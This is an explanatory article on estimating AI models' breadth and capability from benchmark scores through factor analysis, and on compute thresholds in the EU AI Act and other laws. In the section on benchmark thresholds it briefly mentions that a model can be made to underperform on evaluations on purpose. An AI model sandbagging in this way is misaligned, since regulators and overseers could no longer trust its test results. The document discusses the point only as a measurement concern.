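# Measuring the Generality of AI Models as a Latent Factor for Legal Thresholds

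## Benchmarks, latent factors and breadth of capability

A general-purpose AI model is a trained system, usually a large language model, that can do many different kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing a program and working through a statistics problem. Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to such models, with heavier duties for the most capable, so they need a way to decide which models qualify. They usually estimate capability from training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model is subject to the heavier duties once its training compute passes a set figure.

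Compute is an input, though, and two models trained with the same amount can differ considerably in capability, for instance because one had better training data. The alternative is to measure performance directly. Developers already run their models through public tests, and psychologists have spent more than a century developing ways to infer a few underlying abilities from a person's scores on many tests. Researchers now apply these methods to AI models. They have also adopted the psychologists' terms, some of which can easily mislead, especially "general".

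### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU-Pro, for instance, has ten-option multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. GPQA-diamond contains questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 contains the hardest of five grades of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of programming exercises.

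Running many models on several benchmarks produces a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), includes such a table for 33 models and these four benchmarks. The scores date from about February 2025, and newer models have long since surpassed all 33. Six of the rows follow as examples.

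| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.694 | 0.444 | 0.377 | 0.811 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.430 | 0.278 | 0.134 | 0.726 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 |

In the first four rows, a model that does well in one column tends to do well in the others, as one would expect. The last two rows break this pattern, apparently because a score depends on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model for its time, but in this run it kept reaching the output length limit before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the row as faulty and warn that the table may contain more such cases. Llama 2 7B seems to be one, since it is a small, old model that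 beats GPT-4o on hard mathematics but fails nearly everything on MMLU-Pro.

Real score tables are also incomplete. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the cells. The rest were empty because developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and because new benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out.

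The columns also lack a common unit. Random guessing scores about 25% on the original MMLU, which has four options per question, and 10% on MMLU-Pro. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the JRC, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject a plain average of benchmark scores as a measure of competence, partly because benchmarks differ in difficulty.

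### Spearman's inference

The idea that one quantity might lie behind many scores goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) ranked 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom had music lessons, in Classics, French, English, mathematics, musical ability and pitch discrimination (how small a difference between two tones a boy could hear). He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, a positive manifold.

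The correlations also followed an order, in which each of the other five measures correlated most strongly with Classics, and French ranked next. This order makes sense if all six measures depend on one common factor to different degrees, because the measure that depends on it most will correlate best with the others. Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because they are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The rest of each measure was specific to it, except that closely related subjects shared something extra. For example, two Latin exercises had a common element that overlapped heavily, but not completely, with the common element of two French exercises.

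Spearman inferred the common function, which nobody had observed. This makes it a latent factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of observed scores. A general factor is the single latent factor that accounts for most of what a set of test scores have in common.

To show that this sort of inference can work, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at a target marked with numbered bands. Both aimed at the same series of numbers, and the numbers they hit served as error-prone measurements of that series. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, which would seem to suggest that they had aimed at different series. But the man's rounds correlated with one another at only 0.74, and the woman's at only 0.36. Correcting for these errors gave an estimated correlation of 1.00 between the two series they aimed at, which is correct because the series were identical.

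One could check the correction for the shooters by asking what they had aimed at, but there is no such check for schoolboys. The correction also worked less neatly on the real data than in the demonstration. It gave correlations of 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other, although no true correlation can exceed 1. Spearman averaged these with the results of a second method and reported a perfect correspondence, but samples this small could hardly support such an exact figure.

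Spearman left the nature of the common function open, and psychologists have argued about it ever since. Krakauer separates two claims that people in this debate often confuse. One is that test scores correlate closely enough for a single number to summarise them well. The other is that a single capacity causes the correlations. The first can be true without the second. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that if each test draws on a large number of small mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, and this overlap alone produces positive correlations. A later theory, mutualism, proposes that separate abilities help one another grow as a child develops. Both accounts predict a positive manifold, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively, so finding one does not show which account is right.

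AI models also show a positive manifold. Across eight benchmarks, Krakauer found that all 28 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82, though a correlation could rest on as few as five models. In a partly different set of six benchmarks, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. Positive correlations among AI models also have mundane explanations specific to AI. Developers train their models on overlapping bodies of text, and newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a table mixing models from 2019 and 2025 would show positive correlations almost regardless of what the benchmarks measured.

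### Three ways to get from scores to a latent quantity

Principal component analysis summarizes a table of benchmark scores without a theory of what produced them. The benchmarks are first put on a common scale so that none dominates merely because its scores vary more. Each model is then a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. The first principal component is the direction along which the models vary most, and a model's score on it is its position along that direction. This score is a weighted sum of the model's rescaled benchmark scores. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, the weights are usually also positive, and the first component behaves much like an average.

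Factor analysis starts from a simple theory that each score reflects a few latent factors shared by several tests, something specific to the test, and error. The analyst decides how many factors to allow, usually with the help of a statistical rule, and names each factor after looking at which tasks depend on it most. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 29 early language models and 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive, with a mean of 0.56, but three factors described the data better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The sample was small for the method and the model fitted the data rather poorly, so the finding of exactly three factors deserves little weight. Still, the study is a reason not to infer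 the number of factors from positive correlations alone.

Item response theory works with single questions instead of total scores. It places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on how far ability exceeds difficulty. By a common convention, a test-taker's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The method treats a right answer to a hard question as different evidence from a right answer to an easy one and, given some overlap, can compare models that took different tests. However, the difficulty estimates depend on who takes the test. On human tests, a question is hard if many people fail it, and the population of people changes slowly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that AI systems are a small population in constant flux, so difficulties estimated from them may shift too often to be useful.

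### Level, breadth and the general factor

People use "general" for at least two different properties of a model. Its capability level is how difficult the tasks it can do are. Its generality, or breadth, is how wide a range of distinct kinds of task it can do competently. People often also mix in the general factor, which describes how scores vary together across many models and so is not a property of any single model. Removing half the models from a table of scores may change the general factor without making any remaining model broader or narrower.

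In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish a general factor from the generality of an individual agent. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, whether that level is high or low. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that used arithmetic progressions performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that followed such progressions and failed simple ones that followed other patterns. In a second experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the results, so there was no substantial general factor, yet some individuals were highly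 general.

Breadth can also be high when capability level is low. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes two hypothetical agents, one perfect up to difficulty 5 and the other perfect up to difficulty 2. Both are as general as the paper's measure allows, but the first is more capable. Other writers define breadth by coverage alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, as described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five grades, from mastery of one specific task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

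To illustrate the distinction, suppose a tester has scored two models in the four domains that Burden and colleagues consider most relevant to general-purpose models. Each score is the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4 | 6 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4 | 6 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4 | 3 |
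| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** |

A and B have the same arithmetic mean, and a first principal component with nearly equal weights would barely distinguish them. But A is equally good in all four domains, while B is excellent in two and very weak in one. If competence means level 4, A is competent in four domains and B in two. Other kinds of average do distinguish them. For example, the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores heavily, is 4 for A and 2.4 for B.

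The comparison depends on the chosen competence threshold and list of domains, which the table doesn't make clear. If the threshold rises to level 5, A is no longer competent in any domain, while B is still competent in two. Breadth can therefore be measured only relative to a level that someone has to choose. Merging B's two strong domains into one lowers its average to 3.3 but leaves A's at 4.

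Even the unevenness of a profile can mislead if the difficulty of the tasks is unknown. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues construct two agents with the same average score over six tasks. One has steady scores and so looks broader, while the other fails two tasks completely. But those two tasks are hard, and the agent that failed them does consistently well on easy questions of every kind. The steady agent gets every question in one domain wrong, including the easy ones.

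The European Commission (2025) announced six outside studies on how to assess general-purpose models under the AI Act, including the two that propose using test scores. Any such proposal depends on whether a model's breadth can be estimated reliably, so that using different benchmarks, or including different models in the comparison, would give much the same result. If it can, the next question is whether the estimate is good enough to base legal duties on, when a small difference in score could decide whether a developer has them.

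## What the law needs a measure to decide

The EU's AI Act first separates general-purpose AI models from all others, then picks out the most capable of the general-purpose ones. The first step is about breadth and the second is mostly about capability level, so a score that suits one may be little use for the other. The European Commission currently relies mainly on training compute for both.

Each decision brings duties for the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of any general-purpose model must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The provider of a model "with systemic risk" must also evaluate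 the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Breadth first, then level

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many kinds of product. It sets no number of tasks, no standard of competence and no rule for telling tasks apart. The lack of a rule for telling tasks apart could by itself decide a case, because a model that only translates covers a great many tasks if translating from French and translating from German are distinct, but only one if they count as the same task.

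Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to setting a number, using a model's size as a proxy for its generality. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) "should be considered to display significant generality" if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict some parts of the data from others.

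The second decision, whether a model has systemic risk, applies only to general-purpose models. A chess program that beats every human is extremely capable at one task, but it is not a general-purpose model, so it cannot be classified this way. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII that include parameters, training data, compute, number of users and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations.

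Only one of the two standards changes as models improve. The definition of a general-purpose model does not refer to other models, so a language model that qualified in 2023 still qualifies, however many better ones have appeared since. The standard for high-impact capabilities depends on what the best models can do, and the European Commission states that it does not interpret the term as a fixed level. When a provider disputes the classification, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model finished today with the abilities of a leading 2023 model would be general-purpose, but far behind the most advanced models.

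Breadth has some role in the second decision. The evaluation results listed in Annex XIII include the number of tasks a model can do without additional training. Under Recital 111, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality", as well as of capabilities and systemic risk, so a measure of level that ignored breadth altogether would fit the recital badly.

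### How 10²³ operations came to stand for breadth

The Commission's guidelines give providers a test for the first definition. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

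The European Commission gives practical reasons for this choice. It considers a precise list of required tasks unfeasible because general-purpose models have so many uses, and many small companies need a test they can apply easily. Training compute also combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model reads). In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It includes the language condition because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other type of output.

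To find the right figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters.

| Type of model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Image | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Language | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Language | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Language | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language | 2.6 | 1.5 |
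| Language | 3.8 | 0.75 |

The largest model in the table has nearly four times the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98, but it used the least compute and falls below the guidelines' 10²³ threshold. The smallest model is above the threshold, although it has fewer than a billion parameters. By the six-times formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³. If its developer stopped at 3.3 trillion, as the largest model's developer did, it would reach only a fifth of the threshold and could qualify under the recital but not under the guidelines.

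The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. It raised the figure to 10²³ because several of its original examples below that level came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research, and it thought these did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is a reasonable ground for sparing small developers, but the guidelines give no evidence that models between the two figures are narrower than those above.

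Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has counted at least 201 models above the 10²³ FLOP line and another 126 that might be above it, according to the news site The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The criterion also has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets it, because it generates text, but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same is true under the guidelines of models that only read text aloud or generate music with sung lyrics. A model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough.

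These examples are easy because each model performs one task. A model specialised in programming that can also explain mathematics and draft letters would be much harder to classify. The provider and the Commission could not rely on compute, because the exceptions exist for cases where compute gives the wrong answer, so they would need some way to measure breadth. Under a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future. The framework of Burden and colleagues, which assesses competence domain by domain, is a proposal for making this first decision.

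### The case for a compute threshold

For the second decision, Article 51(2) of the Act sets a numerical threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider may try to rebut the presumption.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the studies for the Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest defence of this approach. It argues that compute is the best proxy available before a model is released. Large training runs take months and are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know shortly before the main run starts whether it will cross the threshold. The Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Before training, a developer can forecast a model's benchmark scores but cannot measure them.

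Compute is also easy to estimate. One method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed actually achieved, and the other is the six-times formula. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when the thresholds under discussion are a factor of ten apart. The two methods need different information, so a regulator can use one to check the other. Cloud companies' records could also confirm how much computing a customer bought, but checking them would be difficult for the EU because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

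Training compute is linked to capability, but only loosely. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. Compute also helps somewhat to predict average performance across many benchmarks. But Erben and colleagues report that it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, which is a serious weakness in a proxy for breadth.

### Where compute misleads

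Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, through better data, model designs and training methods. As a result, the models above a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year, and some models that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it now fall below it. A regulator should lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to cover every model above a given capability level, or raise it as the largest training runs grow if it wants to cover only the leading models. The Act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

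Training after the main run can add a lot of capability for little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. This gain was on one kind of problem, and they caution that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across domains. A model's compute may therefore understate its level in one domain but be a fairer guide to its breadth.

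Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make a model's official compute total a poor guide to its ability. The European Commission requires providers to count the computation that generates private training data, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, then 10²⁴ generating data with it and another 10²⁴ training a small model on that data. The small model's official total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold, even if it has inherited much of the large model's ability. Counting the large model's compute in full would overstate the ability of small models, because every one distilled from it would appear to be at the frontier.

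Reasoning at run time is even harder to account for. A model can perform much better when it writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, or tries many answers and selects one. This extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so the training total doesn't include it. Erben and colleagues regard it as outside the scope of a threshold for developers, unless the developer uses the same techniques during training. Excluding it keeps the accounting simple, but the same training total can then correspond to quite different levels of capability.

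One of their suggestions for enforcement has the same problem. They propose looking for models that score unusually well for their declared compute, since the developer may have under-reported it. But a developer that reported its compute accurately and had a better training method would produce the same pattern. The regulator would need further evidence to distinguish under-reporting from better training, though for finding advanced models the high score would matter more than the reason for it.

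Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and leave smaller but dangerous models to the Commission's power of designation. They do not claim that compute can track a particular capability level over time. This is their answer to Sara Hooker's objection that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. It is a fair answer as a matter of law, but designation requires someone to judge a model's capabilities directly, so the hard cases still require a way to measure them.

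Their objections to benchmark thresholds are that scores vary with the wording of prompts, that most benchmarks are narrow, that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, and that testing has to wait until the model exists. Combining scores from many benchmarks would help with the first two. The wait rules out benchmarks only if the regulator must act before training ends. The regulator could use compute as an early warning and correct it later with tests. Nothing in the Act prevents this. Article 51 already calls for "indicators and benchmarks" in evaluating high-impact capabilities, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a combined benchmark score for this second decision.

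### The 10²⁵ line at the end of 2026

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected it for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates from 25 to about 2,000. Later counts attributed to Epoch AI are much nearer the bottom of that range, but they disagree. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) gives 12 "notable" models in April, while its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gives more than 30 in May. Both are brief second-hand reports, and their counts may differ because they include different sets of models. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, so any outside count is partly guesswork.

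There is less doubt that the threshold has fallen behind the largest models. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half. If the trend has held since the Act entered into force in August 2024, the largest training runs are now about 25 to 40 times bigger. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that 10²⁵ would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than the authorities could examine properly.

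Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the European Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. The Commission has said that it could change the threshold, add others, or both. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria as less urgent. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

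The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone and simplify the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. It did not change the definitions of general-purpose models and high-impact capabilities, Article 51, the 10²⁵ figure or Annex XIII. The Commission can still revise the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

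A new measure could therefore enter EU law without a new statute. The Commission could add a benchmark to Article 51 or specify in Annex XIII how evaluations should count. Providers would then need to know which score applied on which date, because the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* still gives them two weeks to notify the Commission. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a provider's competitors and customers would see the result.

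### Laws outside the EU and a test-score definition

Other legislatures have mostly chosen compute thresholds too, but set them higher. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines foundation models partly by "generality of output" and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Like the EU's definition, this describes breadth but provides no way to measure it. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer's duties depend partly on its size. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

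The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold that required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those above the threshold if their own compute cost more than $5 million, which would close much of the gap that distillation leaves in the EU's accounting. Amendments that the governor negotiated before signing the act that December brought it closer to California's law.

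South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on AI systems above a compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10²⁶. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, uses the same figure for the "advanced" systems it would cover. None of these four measures uses a capability score to decide which models it applies to.

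In 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, one proposal would have defined general-purpose AI by a score on an official EU test of generality. The test would have measured breadth directly, so a transcription model would have failed it however much compute its developer had used. But the EU would have needed to decide which tasks to include, how to weight them, and what score counted as a pass. It would also have needed to replace tasks as models mastered them, without changing what a pass meant.

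## Extracting a general factor from a table of scores

An official test of generality would need a weight for each of its tasks, and people would disagree about questions such as whether mathematics should count for more than translation. Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis avoid that disagreement by deriving the weights from the scores. But the analyst still makes choices at nearly every step, and these largely determine whether the result is one general factor or several narrower ones.

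### Preparing the table

The analyst first decides which models to include. Anyone can adjust an open model slightly and upload the result, so public leaderboards contain many near-copies. Counting each one would make the sample look larger than it is. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and cut them to 591, mainly by removing likely duplicates.

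The analyst must then deal with missing scores. The simplest solution is to drop incomplete rows or columns. Krakauer, for example, used only the 19 models that had scores on all five core benchmarks. The analyst can also fill the gaps with estimates. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled fewer than 1% of the cells, too few to have much effect on the result. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes any model with at least eight scores and fills each gap from the five most similar models. This keeps more models, but it assumes that the missing scores follow the pattern of the observed ones, so it may strengthen the correlations the analyst is trying to measure.

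The next step is to standardise each score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's score, m is the average score on that benchmark and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores spread. A z of 1 means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark. Ruan and colleagues subtracted the average but did not divide by s, since most of their scores already lay between 0 and 1. This gave more influence to benchmarks with a wider spread of scores. In their data, scores run from about 0.27 to 0.89 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but only from about 0.32 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

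Finally, the analyst calculates the correlation between each pair of benchmarks by multiplying each model's two z scores together, adding up the products across models and dividing by the number of models minus one. With p benchmarks, this gives a p × p table of correlations, R. The diagonal entries are 1 because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself.

### The first principal component

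The first principal component (PC1) is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most between models:

PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ, where w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ² = 1

Without the condition on the weights, making them larger would increase the variance indefinitely. The best weights solve the equation Rw = λw, in which λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. The equation has p solutions. The one with the largest eigenvalue gives PC1, the next gives PC2, and so on. The components are uncorrelated. Since each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, the total variance is p, and PC1 explains a share λ₁/p of it.

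Suppose that all p benchmarks correlate with one another at r. They then all get the same weight, and λ₁ is the sum of any row of R, which contains one 1 and p − 1 copies of r. PC1 therefore explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

Four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.6 give 2.8/4, or 70%. Each of the other three components explains 10%.

PC1 would explain 25% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, so 70% is weaker evidence for a single ability than it sounds. The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair correlates at 0.6, PC1 explains 70% with four benchmarks but 61% with forty, so percentages from studies of different sizes are not directly comparable.

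More seriously, quite different tables can give the same figure. Suppose that two of the four benchmarks test programming and the other two test mathematics, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.45 between benchmarks from different pairs. The average correlation is still 0.6, and PC1 still weights all four equally and explains 70% of the variance. But PC2 now contrasts programming with mathematics and explains 25%, up from 10%.

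The 70% figure means that one weighted average preserves most of the differences between the models in the table, which makes the average useful for ranking them. The figure does not establish that a single ability lies behind the scores, since the second table has two distinct abilities. A model with a high PC1 score is also not necessarily broad, because an average can hide an uneven profile.

### How factor analysis treats error

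PCA has no error term. If the analyst keeps all p components, they reproduce the table exactly, including any faulty scores. Factor analysis, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out, adds a term for whatever the factors do not account for. With one factor, the model for benchmark j is:

zⱼ = aⱼf + eⱼ

Here f is the model's unobserved level on the factor, and the loading aⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The last term, eⱼ, combines random error with anything peculiar to that benchmark. The method assumes that these leftover terms do not correlate across benchmarks. The factors must then produce all the correlations between benchmarks. In matrix form, with A for the table of loadings:

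R = AAᵀ + U

The table U has the leftover variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A benchmark's communality is the share of its variance that comes from the factors, and it equals the sum of the benchmark's squared loadings.

In the example with equal correlations, all benchmarks have the same loading, and the correlation between any two is the square of that loading. The correlation is 0.6, so each loading is 0.77. The factor explains 60% of the variance, ten percentage points less than PC1. The extra ten points are variance specific to single benchmarks, which PC1 includes because it is a sum of the observed scores.

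Principal axis factoring, a common way to estimate the loadings, removes this excess step by step. It can start from the PCA solution, in which each squared loading is 0.70. Replacing the 1s on the diagonal of R with 0.70 and recalculating gives a squared loading of 0.625. The next round gives 0.606, and further rounds approach 0.60.

With many benchmarks of similar quality, the two methods nearly agree (61% and 60% for forty benchmarks), but they can differ more when one benchmark is noisy or unlike the rest. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) favors factor analysis for questions of validity because it attributes to the factors only the variance that the benchmarks share.

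Once the loadings are known, the analyst can estimate each model's factor score. The usual method, regression, multiplies the model's standardised scores by AᵀR⁻¹. This gives more weight to benchmarks that depend strongly on the factor and less to those that largely repeat one another.

### Deciding how many factors to keep

The oldest rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component with a smaller eigenvalue explains less than a single benchmark. The rule is easy to apply, but trivial differences can change the result. In the table with two pairs, the second eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the rule discards the contrast between programming and mathematics. If the correlation within each pair were 0.91, the rule would keep it.

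A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst keeps the components before the point where the steep drop levels off. Careful analysts can easily disagree about where that point is.

Parallel analysis replaces this judgement with a comparison to random data. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a set share, typically 95%, of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random cut-off of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the analysis kept one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components passed the test.

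A component that passes is larger than chance would produce, but it may not be a distinct ability. Ilić and Gignac also cite a simulation study in which the method found the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

All these rules belong to exploratory analysis, which derives the structure from the data. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies a structure in advance and tests how well it reproduces the correlations. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme candidate structures. In one, every benchmark measures its own ability and the abilities are uncorrelated. In the other, a single general factor accounts for everything except error. A positive manifold rules out the first structure, but the second may also fit the data poorly.

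### Rotation

With two or more factors, the data do not determine the loadings uniquely. The analyst can rotate the factors, like turning the axes on a map without moving the towns, and the new loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts rotate factors because the result is usually easier to interpret.

Factor analysis of the table with two pairs first gives a general factor, with loadings of 0.82 on all four benchmarks, and a second factor that separates programming from mathematics. They explain 67.5% and 22.5% of the variance. Varimax, the most popular rotation, is designed to find uncorrelated factors that load heavily on some benchmarks and lightly on others. Applied to the same data, it replaces the general factor and the second factor with a programming factor and a mathematics factor. Each has loadings of 0.92 on its own pair and 0.25 on the other, and explains 45%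 of the variance.

*One Capability or Many?* warns about this effect. An oblique rotation, such as oblimin, avoids it by allowing the factors to correlate. In the example, each pair then loads 0.95 on its own factor and 0 on the other. The two factors have a correlation of 0.5, which is what remains of the general factor.

### Hierarchical omega

A bifactor model keeps both levels. Each benchmark depends on a general factor and possibly also on a group factor that it shares with similar benchmarks. Hierarchical omega then gives the share of the variance in the total score, the sum of all the standardised scores, that comes from the general factor alone:

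ωₕ = (sum of the general-factor loadings)² / (sum of all the entries in R)

In the table with equal correlations, the four loadings of 0.77 add up to 3.1 and the entries in R add up to 11.2, so ωₕ is 3.1²/11.2, or 0.86. In the table with two pairs, the entries also add up to 11.2, but the general factor has to account only for the 0.45 correlations between pairs, so its loadings are 0.67 and ωₕ is 0.64.

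| | Equal correlations | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by PC1 | 70% | 70% |
| Variance explained by PC2 | 10% | 25% |
| Hierarchical omega | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Omega therefore distinguishes two tables that PC1's share of the variance cannot. Its weakness is that it rises with the number of tests, because the variance specific to each test averages out in a longer sum. Twelve benchmarks that all correlate with each other at only 0.6 would give an omega of 0.95.

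### The first studies of language models

Burnell and colleagues took scores for 29 models, dating from 2020 to early 2023, from HELM, a collection of 34 tasks. They dropped seven tasks because of missing scores, overlap or an unclear connection to any cognitive ability. The scree plot suggested three or four factors, and the Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, suggested three. After an oblique rotation, the three factors were comprehension, which explained 33% of the variance, language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

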